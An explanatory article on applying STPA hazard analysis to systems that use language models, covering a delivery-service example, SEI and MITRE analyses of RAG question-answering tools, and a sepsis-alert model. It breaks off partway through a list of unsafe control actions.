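# When an Inaccurate Model Output Becomes a Hazard in System-Level Hazard Analysis

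## What counts as a hazard, and where a model's output enters a control loop

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which analysts work out how a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, trace the practice to military technology of the 1940s and note that AI developers have been slow to adopt it. That has begun to change. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has recently been applied to the most capable general-purpose models.

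A hazard analyst starts from a harm and works backwards, whereas people who evaluate language models often measure how many answers are right. The analyst includes a wrong answer only if it could lead to the harm, which depends on who receives the answer, what they do with it and what else they know.

### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer behind STPA, begins her argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) with the claim that a system can be unsafe even if all its parts work. The claim depends on her definitions. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and a failure is a lapse from those requirements. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are events that bring an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Because only failure is defined relative to requirements, a loss can occur without one. For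 example, if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and software both did what their designers had specified. The software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors on the landing legs. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced spurious signals. This noise was normal and expected, but the software treated it as a touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as distinct from one that begins with a broken part. In *An STPA Primer* (2013), she writes that software can do the same thing every time, implement its requirements perfectly and still be unsafe if the requirements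 describe unsafe behaviour.

A system can also be unreliable but safe. Engineers design fail-safe equipment so that a breakdown leaves it in a harmless state. Human operators who ignore a procedure count as unreliable, but they sometimes prevent an accident by doing so when the procedure is wrong for the circumstances. Reliability and safety can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

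Accuracy is a kind of reliability, because it measures how often a model's output meets one requirement, that it match the facts. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies the argument to AI systems, which can reach a hazardous state even when every AI component operates exactly as its developers trained it to. Leveson's cases show that reliable parts can produce an accident, but they don't show how often better parts would have prevented one, so they are not evidence that accuracy is unimportant.

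### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, controllers keep a system safe by holding it within limits, such as keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart or toxic chemicals inside the plant. An accident means that control was inadequate somewhere, whether or not anything broke. STPA applies the model to a system before an accident happens, and its companion CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies it afterward.

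The landing of an Airbus A320 in Warsaw introduces most of the vocabulary. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway and are dangerous in the air, so the A320's software blocked them until the aircraft was down. Leveson, in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, goes round the loop one step at a time:

1. The aircraft touched down, but the wheels hydroplaned on a wet runway, and the feedback to the software indicated that it had not landed.
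2. The software's process model, its internal record of the state of the aircraft, therefore held that the aircraft was still flying.
3. The pilots' own process model was correct. They knew they were on the ground and commanded reverse thrust.
4. The software ignored the command, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a small hill.

In these terms, a controller is a person, program or organisation that issues control actions to a controlled process. It chooses them using a control algorithm (for people, a procedure or a habitual way of deciding) and a process model, which is kept up to date by feedback from the process. The control structure connects all the loops in a system, with controllers that have more authority placed higher. The Warsaw software contained a false proposition about the world, as an inaccurate language model's output might. This led to an accident because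 the software had the authority to block the pilots' commands, and the runway was too short and too wet for the brakes alone.

### The four steps on an invented delivery service

Suppose a company delivers medical supplies to people's homes, including bandages and the fluid that some kidney patients need for home dialysis. When a customer writes to ask when an order will arrive, a language model reads the question and the order record and drafts a reply with a date in it. A clerk reads the draft and sends it. The analysis here uses the method in the STPA handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose four steps also form the core of the industry standard that *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) presents.

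The first step is to identify losses and hazards. A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, so they draw up the list. It can include leaked data or a damaged reputation as well as injury. For the delivery service, two losses are enough: injury to or death of a customer (L-1), and loss of money or customers (L-2).

The analysts then draw the system boundary around the things that the designers can at least partly control. The warehouse, the software, the clerks and the contract with a courier firm lie inside it. Snow lies outside, and so does the question of whether the local hospital has fluid to spare. A hazard belongs inside the boundary: it is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if the environment is at its worst. For example:

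> H-1: The delivery service has no essential supplies due to reach a customer before that customer's stock runs out [L-1, L-2].

On a good day the hospital lends the customer a few bags and nobody comes to harm. H-1 was a hazard all the same.

Leveson and Thomas say a hazard should describe the whole system and leave the causes open. The sentence most people would write first, "the model gives a wrong delivery date", breaks these rules because it names a component and describes a possible cause. Their reason for the rules is that analysts who write the wrong date into the hazard will spend the rest of the exercise looking for wrong dates and overlook other causes, such as a van breaking down. "Snow closes the road" fails because the company cannot control the snow. "A customer depends on dialysis fluid" fails because it describes the ordinary condition of the business, as "aircraft in flight"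 does for an airline. "The service makes an unsafe delivery" is circular, since the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means.

The same form works for AI systems at a much larger scale. One hazard in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is that safeguards do not match a deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. This hazard is a mismatch between two parts of a system rather than any single model output.

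Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. Here, the service must schedule essential supplies to arrive before the customer's stock runs out. If the service violates this constraint, a second one requires it to detect that no delivery is due in time and get supplies to the customer some other way.

The second step is to model the control structure. The clerk is a controller who can send or rewrite the reply and order an emergency delivery by courier. The warehouse and its vans are the controlled process. Managers sit above the clerk and set her procedures. Leveson and Thomas suggest deriving the feedback each controller needs from its responsibilities, and doing so here exposes a gap that exists even if the model makes no mistake. The clerk has to order a courier whenever the regular delivery will come too late, so she needs to know when the order will arrive and when the customer's stock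 will run out. The draft gives her the arrival date, but she learns when the stock will run out only if the customer happens to mention it.

**Step three: unsafe control actions.** An unsafe control action (UCA) is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types and hold that there can be no others. For the clerk's courier order they might read:

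- Not given: the clerk does not order a courier delivery when the regular delivery will arrive after the customer's stock has run out [H-1].
- Given: the clerk orders a courier delivery for a customer with weeks of stock when the warehouse is down to its last carton and another customer needs it [H-1].
- Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order: the clerk orders a courier delivery after the day's last van has left, when the customer's stock runs out overnight [H-1].
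- Stopped too soon or applied too long: the clerk ends a series of temporary courier deliveries before the regular ones have resumed [H-1].

The last type applies only to actions that have a duration. Each entry gives the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. The context has to be the true state, not what the controller believes, because a false belief is a cause and causes belong to the next step. The model's wrong date is therefore not in this list.

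A UCA does not always lead to a hazard. For example, the clerk's colleague may notice the problem an hour later. Leveson and Thomas keep the entry even where a safeguard exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and the safeguard may fail. Analysts therefore can't call an inaccurate output harmless just because the clerk usually catches it. It is harmless with respect to H-1 only if it cannot lead to a patient without fluid, as with a wrong date on an order of bandages. That error may still cost the company money, in which case the analysts need to define another hazard to cover the loss.

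The fourth step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe action would not take effect. The model's wrong date enters the analysis at this step. A customer writes that her fluid will run out on 9 May and asks when her order will come. The warehouse has postponed the delivery to 12 May but has not updated the order record, so the model drafts a reply giving 8 May as the delivery date. The clerk sees nothing to contradict it, sends the reply and does not order a courier.

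The same hazard can also arise without any error by the model. If the customer does not say when her stock runs out, the draft correctly gives 12 May, and the clerk sends it because he has no reason to think the date is a problem. Or the clerk does order the courier, but the courier firm loses the booking. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons for unsafe behaviour by a controller: physical failure, a bad control algorithm, an unsafe instruction from another controller, and a flawed process model. A process model can go wrong in four ways: the feedback is incorrect, the controller misreads or ignores it, it comes late or never, or the designers never provided for it. The lost booking fits none of these categories, because the controller acted correctly.

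*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies the four UCA types to a real tool that uses a language model to carry out hazard analyses, and finds a similar spread of hazards. Two of them, an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed while validation errors are unresolved, could occur even if everything the model wrote was correct.

### Three positions for the same date

Each arrow in a control structure represents a control action, feedback or other information. A date from the model can be part of any of these, and the type determines what else must go wrong before H-1 occurs.

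In the design so far, the date serves as **feedback**, because the clerk learns the state of an order from the draft. A wrong date leads to the hazard only if it hides the problem, the clerk believes it, and she could have acted on the correct date. If the true date is 12 May, a draft that gives 8 May hides the problem, but one that gives 15 May would still prompt her to order the courier she needs. She might not believe the draft if she also checks a carrier's tracking page and trusts it more. And if no courier runs before 9 May, the service would have ended up in the same hazardous state even with a correct date, although the customer would at least have known to try the hospital.

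**The date as a control action.** Suppose the company removes the clerk. The software now sends the reply and writes the same date into the warehouse schedule. The warehouse staff load the vans by that schedule, so the date has become an instruction. The warehouse could deliver on 8 May and the customer runs out on the 9th, but the model writes 18 May. The staff load the parcel for the 18th, and it arrives that day, as the reply said it would.

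That reply was accurate as a forecast, because the warehouse shipped on the date the model had written. It was also an unsafe control action (UCA), because safety depended on when the customer's fluid would run out. H-1 follows only if the date falls after the 9th, the warehouse obeys it, and no person or program can compare the schedule with the customer's stock in time. If the date is too early but the fluid is in the warehouse, the customer receives it sooner. If the fluid is not there, the staff cannot carry out the instruction, and whether H-1 follows depends on when the next consignment comes in. The other types of UCA also apply. If the model writes no date and the order never enters the schedule, the customer goes without fluid, even though there is no output to check for accuracy.

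**How a wrong date affects a process model.** A customer asks for the latest day on which she can order and still have fluid by 9 May. The reply gives 6 May, but the right answer is 2 May. She is also a controller, because she decides when to order. The reply changes her belief about how the delivery service behaves, though not about the state of any order. Leveson and Thomas count beliefs about a process's dynamics and capabilities as part of the process model. She may have plenty of fluid this month and come to no harm, but next month she orders only three days before she runs out because she believes that is enough time.

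The error leads to H-1 only if she remembers the answer, relies on it, keeps no reserve, and isn't corrected in time. An order confirmation with the true delivery date would correct her, if it came early enough to arrange an emergency delivery. Correct outputs can also make a process model less accurate. After months of accurate dates, a clerk may reasonably conclude that the drafts need no checking, and so miss the next wrong date. Rismani and colleagues regard this kind of mismatch between what users believe about an AI tool and how it behaves as characteristic of tools used by people without specialist training.

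These positions overlap. Feedback takes effect by changing a process model, and one reply can be on the clerk's screen, in the warehouse schedule and in the customer's memory at the same time. Leveson and Thomas say that if analysts mistake a control action for feedback, step four will usually find the scenarios that step three missed. That is fair for finding scenarios, but the ambiguity matters more when writing a requirement for the model, because the requirement depends on how the output is used. A date used as feedback should match the carrier's latest information. A date used to schedule the van has to fall before the customer runs out. A rule of thumb that a customer will remember for months should allow for a slow delivery, even if most deliveries are quick.

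The model's position in the control loop can also change while the software stays the same. Rismani and colleagues observe that an AI assistant may support human decisions in one setting and effectively act as a controller in another, where the organisation requires people to follow the assistant's output. A manager at the delivery company could make this change with a memo telling clerks not to alter the dates in drafts, because clerks would still press "send" but would no longer decide which dates to send.

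### The same error in a failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is older than STPA and far more familiar in industry. It works from the bottom up. IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)* describes how analysts list the ways each component or process step could fail, trace the effects, and rate each failure mode for severity, frequency and likelihood of going undetected. They multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number and address the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

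In the delivery company, the process step would be "draft the reply" and the failure mode "wrong date". The causes might resemble those in the FMEA of a medical system in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which traces faulty predictions to hardware failure, an unstable model or improper input. Suppose the team rates occurrence at 3 and detection at 4. It might rate severity at 9 with dialysis fluid in mind, for a risk priority number of 108, or at 2 with bandages in mind, for a risk priority number of 24. The model and its error rate are the same in both cases. The paper warns that such ratings are often subjective and the resulting number rather uncertain.

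Unlike STPA, FMEA makes the team estimate how often the model gets a date wrong and how easily someone would notice. A company with limited money needs both estimates. FMEA is weaker when nothing fails. The parcel that arrives on 18 May, as stated, has no row in the table unless somebody has already written down that the date must precede the day the customer runs out, and by then most of the analysis is done. A good team could add rows for the clerk and the warehouse, since BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* describes the current standard as covering human action and interfaces, though without specific guidance for safety applications.

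Opinions differ on how much this matters. *Engineering a Safer World* rejects FMEA for safety analysis altogether. The German car industry's quality body is milder. In a passage on the growing role of software in vehicles, VDA (2025) says that the latest version of FMEA has methodological limitations. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, and cost much less. Other results are less one-sided. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) tested 21 students and found STPA 12% more effective than FMEA on average, but the students who used it needed 22 minutes longer. Sulaman and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results. Neither comparison involved a language model.

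## Two published analyses of systems that answer questions from documents

Two American research organisations have applied STPA to software in which a language model answers questions from a set of documents. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, looked at military planning orders in January 2024. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, looked at intelligence analysis in September 2025. Each published a slide deck. The SEI's system was only proposed and MITRE's was fictional, so neither deck contains data on how often anything went wrong. The SEI treats the wrong answer as the hazard, while for MITRE the danger is that the user doesn't notice the wrong answer or has no way to correct it.

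### How the software arrives at an answer

Both systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Lewis and colleagues introduced the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020).

Suppose an army planner has a 140-page order and wants to know when a fuel convoy must reach a supply point. Annex F, paragraph 4, gives the time as 0600, but an amendment on the last page reads "Annex F, para 4: for 0600 read 0400." The right answer is therefore 0400, and the difference matters because the vehicles that need the fuel leave at 0500.

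Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the order into chunks of about a paragraph each. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Developers train embedding models so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the planner types her question, a compatible embedding model turns that into a vector too, and the retrieval program looks for the chunks closest to it. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a chunk's vector d:

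cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The program passes on the highest-scoring chunks, perhaps the top five. Paragraph 4 scores well because it is about a fuel convoy and an arrival time. The amendment mentions neither fuel nor a convoy, so its vector may be nearer to those of the other amendments than to the question, and the program leaves it out. Another program puts the five chunks and the question into a prompt. The language model answers "0600", and the planner writes 0600 into her timetable.

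Real pipelines often have more stages. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) lists several possible ones: rewriting the question, filtering documents by date or type, adding a keyword search, and reordering or compressing the passages. Any of these can repair an error or introduce one. A keyword search for "Annex F" would have found the amendment, but the planner had no reason to type those words. Automatic rewriting can also make a question worse. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes how a badly formed rewrite fetches off-topic passages that then mislead every later stage.

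The language model in this example made no mistake, since it correctly reported what paragraph 4 says. *Creating a Taxonomy for Retrieval Augmented Generation Applications* (2024) identifies retrieval as the most frequent point of failure, but also covers passages that the software finds but leaves out of the prompt, and answers that omit something the retriever supplied. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) examines cases where a model answers wrongly even though the prompt contains the right evidence. It uses attribution graphs, which map how parts of the input and the model's internal features contribute to an output. In correct answers, the evidence contributed through deeper and more distributed paths that the question constrained, while in errors the paths were shallow and the retrieved text dominated. So the planner might have got "0600" even if both passages had been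 in the prompt.

Evaluators of RAG usually stop at the generated text. According to *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), many evaluations still concentrate on the final answer or on scores for single components. *RAG-TESTER* lists document processing, embeddings, retrieval, prompt construction and generation as the parts of an end-to-end system. A control structure also includes the planner, the controller who sets the convoy's timetable and receives the answer as part of her feedback. Both STPA analyses include a human reader, but the reader's job differs between them.

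### The SEI's analysis of planning orders

In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) considers a question-answering system that might save planning time for commanders and their staffs, who issue orders that can each run to more than 100 pages. Its developers can already draw on ethical principles, benchmarks, toolkits and testing practices, but they can't easily tell which of these matter for this use. Schulker proposes STPA as a way to choose among them.

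In the worked example, the loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard is "System returns wrong answer". The component behaviours that could produce this hazard are in the embedding model, the retrieval of context and the language model's response. To prevent them, Schulker suggests constraints on how developers curate the data, how they automate tests and how often they retrain.

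A longer list has 17 unsafe control actions (UCAs). Grouped by component and by STPA's types, they are:

| Component | Provides something unsafe | Does not provide what it should | Provides it too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | Incorrect vector | Any vector | Vector |
| Retrieval agent | Irrelevant records | Relevant records that exist; any records | Records |
| Language model | Non-factual response; information it should not share | Any response | Response |
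| Whole system and its remote interface | Access for unauthorised people | Input to the system; output to the interface; responses that people can easily use | Response |
| Human | | Oversight of outputs | |

Only one of the 17 entries is a false statement by the language model, while twelve concern something missing or late. The list also goes well beyond the hazard in the worked example, which is the system returning a wrong answer. For example, it includes an intruder getting into the system and receiving a correct answer. Schulker must have had other hazards in mind for entries like that.

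The entries are incomplete by the standards of Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook, which requires each one to state the context that makes the action unsafe. "LLM provides non-factual response" has no context, so a false answer about who signed the order counts the same as a false answer about the convoy. Adding a context, such as "when the planner will use the answer to time a movement", would distinguish them. The list is more useful for identifying causes. It shows that the wrong convoy time could come from the embedding model or the retrieval agent, and that a more truthful language model would not necessarily help.

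Schulker then sets the UCAs against classes of metrics in a grid and marks which classes are relevant to which UCAs. Schulker concludes that some classes of metrics do not bear on the losses that the developers must prevent. For example, response time is relevant to the four UCAs about lateness, but a fast answer can still be false. A developer who collects every available score will therefore spend effort on scores unrelated to a bad planning decision.

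The grid also has gaps where an unsafe action has no suitable metric. Schulker found that the literature on language models, as of January 2024, did not help to measure cyber and information security risks, though research on those risks has grown since. The more general point about matching a measurement to a loss has dated less.

Even a metric of a relevant class can miss the error in question. A benchmark of general factual knowledge, which seems to address the UCA about non-factual responses, would not cover the convoy's arrival time, so the model that answered "0600" might have had an excellent score. To expose this error, the test would need an order with an amendment and a question whose answer the amendment changes.

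### MITRE's reference model

Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, cite Schulker's slides as their source on STPA but apply the method differently. They worked for the Defense Department office responsible for developmental testing, so they wanted an analysis that would lead to a test plan. Their fictional case uses business intelligence as a parallel for intelligence work. An expert in business development uses a RAG system to find patterns in competitors' activities and recommend a response, and to answer senior leaders' questions quickly.

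The researchers collected hazards from published work on generative AI, including a risk profile from the US standards agency NIST, instead of starting from an empty list of losses. They then built a general model that teams can adapt to their own systems. They took this approach because they had found that even experts struggle to produce a reasonably complete set of hazards from a blank page, and that long lists become repetitive.

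In the model, a user enters a query, the RAG system generates an output, the user takes an action or makes a decision, and harm may occur. Access controls, vetting of inputs and user training come before the output. An output can be unacceptable because of its content, such as leaked sensitive information, or because of its quality. A poor-quality answer may be incorrect, irrelevant, incomplete, biased or too certain.

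Charnetzki and Pomales place two kinds of protection, detection and correction, between a poor output and the user's action. Detection depends on provenance (a record of where the answer came from), explainability and vetting of outputs. To correct a poor output, the user must be able to override it or switch to a fallback or a fail-safe. The user also has to rely on the system to the right degree.

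They derive six critical hazard scenarios from this chain. AI experts rate how likely each scenario is on technical grounds, and users or mission experts rate how badly it would affect the mission.

| Critical hazard scenario | AI technical risk | Mission impact | Levels of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of unacceptable quality goes undetected | High | High | System, capability, component, model |
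| User cannot correct output of unacceptable quality | Low | High | System |
| User relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | System |
| Malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | High | Moderate | System, capability, model |
| User engages in unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | System, capability |
| System generates unacceptable content from a harmless prompt | Low | Low | Capability, model |

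The case is fictional, so the ratings demonstrate a procedure rather than measure anything, but the questions behind them are useful. For undetected output, the raters consider whether users will ask for complex reasoning, whether the documents contradict one another, whether an answer will require inference, and how users will judge its quality. The planning order is a problem on the second question because it contains both 0600 and 0400.

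The ratings also reintroduce the estimates of likelihood and severity that FMEA requires and STPA omits. But Charnetzki and Pomales treat the failure to notice an error as a separate scenario, so a team can design and test a remedy for it rather than estimate a number as they would in FMEA.

The four levels of testing cover progressively more of the system:

- At **model level**, testers look at the language model and the embedding model separately, using benchmarks and model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models.
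- At **component level**, they test retrieval and generation. Context precision is roughly the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and context recall is the share of the necessary information that retrieval found. Faithfulness measures whether the answer sticks to the retrieved passages.
- At **capability level**, they test the whole RAG program. They check whether its answers are correct and relevant, and attack it to see whether it misbehaves.
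- At **system level**, they test the program together with its users, to find out whether people notice bad outputs and can deal with them. Questionnaires measure how much the users trust it.

The convoy question shows why one level is not enough. The answer needed two passages and the program retrieved one of them, so context recall is 0.5. If the other four retrieved passages were irrelevant, precision is 0.2. Faithfulness is perfect because the model repeated paragraph 4 accurately, but answer correctness is zero. None of these scores measures what the planner did next.

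### The convoy's arrival time in both analyses

In the SEI's worked example, the hazard occurs as soon as "0600" appears on the planner's screen. The retrieval agent failed to provide a relevant record that existed, and the language model then gave a non-factual response. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that the software must not return a wrong answer. Of the three types of constraint that Schulker lists, data curation could remove the cause entirely if someone merged the amendments into the order before the program indexed it. Automated tests could include questions whose answers an amendment changes. Shorter retraining intervals would do little, since only a paragraph in the order was out of date.

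To test the constraint, developers need a set of questions with known answers. Each wrong answer counts against the software, no matter who would have read it. The test requires no planners, and developers can repeat it after every change, but it covers only the questions that somebody thought of. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, drew on three case studies, in research, education and biomedicine, and concluded that validating a RAG system is feasible only while it is in operation. If that holds for planning orders, some wrong answers will get through any set of tests, and the outcome will depend on what happens after they appear.

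MITRE's model is more useful here. Under this model, the same "0600" is an incorrect output that becomes a critical hazard scenario if the planner doesn't detect the error or can't correct it. The requirements now extend to her screen, training and procedures.

A provenance requirement makes matters worse in this case. The program links its answer to Annex F, paragraph 4, and the planner follows the link, reads "0600" in the order itself and becomes more confident. A link to the source exposes an answer that departs from it, but not one that accurately repeats a paragraph someone has since amended. A narrower requirement, that the program also show every amendment referring to any paragraph it cites, would work. An ordinary text search for "Annex F, para 4" could find those amendments without any change to the language model.

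Software might also detect some errors for her. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* reports that attribution graphs can be the basis for an error detector. Such a detector looks for signs that the model mishandled its evidence, so it would find little here, because the evidence was incomplete but the model handled it well.

Correcting a wrong answer is a separate problem from detecting it. Suppose the planner becomes suspicious half an hour before the convoy must leave to arrive by 0400. Her fallback is the 140-page order, and if she can't find the amendment in that time, she has no correct answer to replace the doubtful one. The telephone number of the officer who wrote the annex would be a better fallback. A requirement for correction therefore needs a time limit based on the convoy's schedule. It also has to cover copies of the answer, because even if the planner corrects her own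 timetable, the drivers will still have the one she sent them an hour earlier.

In a system-level test, testers would give planners a realistic task and plant several wrong answers, rather than use a set of questions with known answers. Some of the wrong answers would contradict the linked source, and others would match an outdated paragraph. The testers would count how many the planners caught, how long it took, and how many they corrected before the deadline. An analyst could derive a similar test from the SEI's list, which includes an unsafe action for a human who provides no oversight. The worked example gives an analyst less reason to do so, because the hazard has already occurred by the time the planner can exercise any oversight.

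Checking also takes time, which the tool is meant to save. Looking up every answer in the order would defeat the tool's purpose, but if the planner looks up none, she will catch errors only by luck. A sensible procedure would have her check only the answers she will act on, such as times, places and quantities of fuel. She would still have to keep checking after weeks of correct answers, despite the temptation to stop, which doctors who review machine-written drafts also face.

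MITRE's model also covers a case in which the output is accurate. Suppose the program finds the amendment and answers "0400". The planner, who remembers reading 0600 in Annex F, decides that the program is wrong and keeps 0600. The convoy arrives an hour after the vehicles have left. Charnetzki and Pomales include this under users who rely on the system too little, and it falls outside "System returns wrong answer".

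### Where the planner stands

Most of the difference between the two placements comes from the system boundary, rather than from disagreement about how dangerous wrong answers are. If the planner is outside the boundary, she is part of the environment, and an STPA analyst assumes the worst case, in which she believes whatever she reads. A wrong answer to a question that matters is then a hazard without further conditions. A firm that sells the software to many armies, and has no say in how their staffs work, is roughly in this position. If the planner is inside the boundary, the organisation can redesign her job as well as the software, and the wrong answer becomes one of several causes of a hazard. Schulker mixes the two by defining a hazard that ends at the software but including the human's actions in the list of unsafe actions.

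Either placement can mislead a team. The hazard "System returns wrong answer" sets a target that no language model has reached, though software that refused every question would meet it. A screen that helps people catch errors would not count towards meeting it. MITRE's placement can tempt a team to leave the errors to the user. STPA's worst-case rule forbids this, and the test plan also guards against it by including tests of the model and the retrieval, as well as the user, under the scenario of undetected output. The number of wrong answers that get past the planner depends on how many the software produces and how many she catches.

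MITRE's placement of the hazard is more useful for an army that controls both the software and the staff who use it, because it keeps the accuracy tests and adds requirements that the SEI's hazard would not have prompted. Its weakness is at the end of the chain, where Charnetzki and Pomales write only that harm may occur. Without a stated loss, a team can't tell which wrong answers matter and may plant trivial errors in its user tests. The SEI's loss, a decision based on faulty information, is more definite, but many such decisions turn out well, so an army would care more about avoiding outcomes such as vehicles stranded without fuel.

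Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, applied STPA to language models used in safety engineering. They also identified risks both in the tool's behaviour and in how people interact with it. They propose validation practices and training for engineers, and say further empirical research is needed to show whether these work.

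The SEI has also continued to work with STPA. "My AI System Works…But Is It Safe to Use?", a post by Schulker, Matthew Walsh and Emil Mathew on the SEI's *Artificial Intelligence Engineering* blog, introduces the method. An SEI webcast (2026) covers accidents caused by design flaws and unsafe interactions as well as by failed components.

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) gives a more revealing example of where errors are placed in an analysis. In its fictional exercise, one operator supervises a swarm of drones that guards the perimeter of a base, and a vision model looks for intruders. The defending team's hazards include "System falsely detects adversarial activity" and "System does not detect adversarial activity".

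These hazards describe the whole system, though they sound like errors of the vision model. If the model misses an intruder in one image but finds him in the next, the system may still have detected him in time, whereas if the alert never reaches the operator, the system has failed even though the model was accurate. A second team, which played the attackers and knew little about the design, listed most of the same hazards. Walsh and colleagues say this makes sense because hazards do not depend on how developers implement a system.

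The planning system could have a hazard of the same kind, in which the staff commits a convoy to a time that is not in the current order. This covers wrong answers that nobody catches, wrong answers that the planner catches too late to correct, and right answers that the planner rejects. The hazard would still apply if the army went back to reading its orders on paper.

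## How the system boundary changes the answer for a sepsis alert and an insulin pump

The SEI and MITRE placed a wrong answer at different points in their analyses, but they also analysed different systems, so the boundary may not explain the whole difference. Rismani and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison because they drew three boundaries around each of three AI systems and applied STPA separately within each boundary. From this work they developed PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people who build machine-learning products. The paper first appeared in October 2024, and the supplement to a later revision lists the hazards for each boundary.

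Two of the three systems that Rismani and colleagues analysed are medical. One is a Dutch model that warns of sepsis in preterm infants and leaves the decision to a clinician. The other is a controller that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without anyone approving each dose. Both were research projects at the time, so the analyses contain no record of harm to patients.

### A model that warns of sepsis

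Late-onset sepsis is a severe infection that begins after the first week of life. Its early signs resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often detect it late. Doctors therefore tend to start antibiotics as soon as they suspect it, although antibiotics have side effects in infants.

Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (2023), in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction*, matched 292 preterm infants who had developed late-onset sepsis with 1,497 who had not. Their model estimates risk from heart rate and oxygen saturation. Its AUC was 0.73 at the moment when clinicians first suspected sepsis, so for a randomly chosen pair of infants, one with sepsis and one without, the model gives the higher risk to the infant with sepsis 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In a simulation of hourly predictions over whole hospital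 stays, the model detected at least 47% of cases before clinicians had suspected them, without exceeding three alarms a day, which the researchers took as the limit for alarm fatigue.

The three boundaries around this model give a wrong prediction three different places:

| Boundary | Hazards include | Where a wrong prediction belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and processing | The training data are mislabelled, unbalanced or too few | Outside the boundary, as a later consequence |
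| Model development and evaluation | The model or its output misses its performance requirements, or nobody can interpret it | In the hazard itself |
| Clinical use | The physician wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late | Among the causes, as an unsafe control action (UCA) or misleading feedback |

Rismani and colleagues give accuracy, precision and recall as examples of performance requirements at the development boundary. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of sepsis cases that the model detects. The handbook's rule against naming a component in a hazard is less of a problem here because the model is the system under analysis. Rismani and colleagues link the hazard to four losses: injury or death of the infant, wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation, and poorer quality of care.

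The hazard at the development boundary concerns a rate rather than any particular infant. Suppose the developers require the model to catch 47% of sepsis cases early with at most three alarms a day. A model that does exactly this meets its requirement, so there is no hazard at that boundary. But it gives no early warning for the other 53% of infants who develop sepsis, and at the clinical boundary, any one of them could be diagnosed too late.

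A model can also score well at the development boundary because of a hazard at the data boundary. One such hazard is a training set that includes features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. For example, a model might learn that infants whose doctor has just ordered a blood culture often turn out to have sepsis. Its predictions would be accurate and its AUC might be excellent, but it would raise the alarm only after the doctor no longer needed one. Van den Berg and colleagues took care to leave out such variables, though testing only for accuracy would have given them no reason to.

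### Missed, false and late alarms

At the clinical boundary, hospital policy determines whether an alarm is feedback or a control action, as company policy did for the dates in the clerk's drafts. Rismani and colleagues drew a control structure for each case. If physicians may ignore the alarm, a wrong alarm is a possible cause of their unsafe control actions (UCAs), such as not ordering a blood culture for an infant with sepsis. If the hospital requires physicians to act on the alarm, the warning system is above them in the control structure, and a wrong alarm is itself a UCA.

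The supplement counts twelve UCAs at this boundary but only summarises them. With a context for each, as the handbook requires, three of those for a mandatory alarm might read:

- **Missed alarm:** The warning system does not raise an alarm when an infant has sepsis and no clinician has yet ordered a test or treatment [late diagnosis].
- **False alarm:** The warning system raises an alarm when an infant has no infection and the ward's rules require antibiotics after every alarm [wrong diagnosis and treatment].
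- **Late alarm:** The warning system raises an alarm for an infant with sepsis only after the infection has gone too far for antibiotics to prevent lasting injury [late diagnosis].

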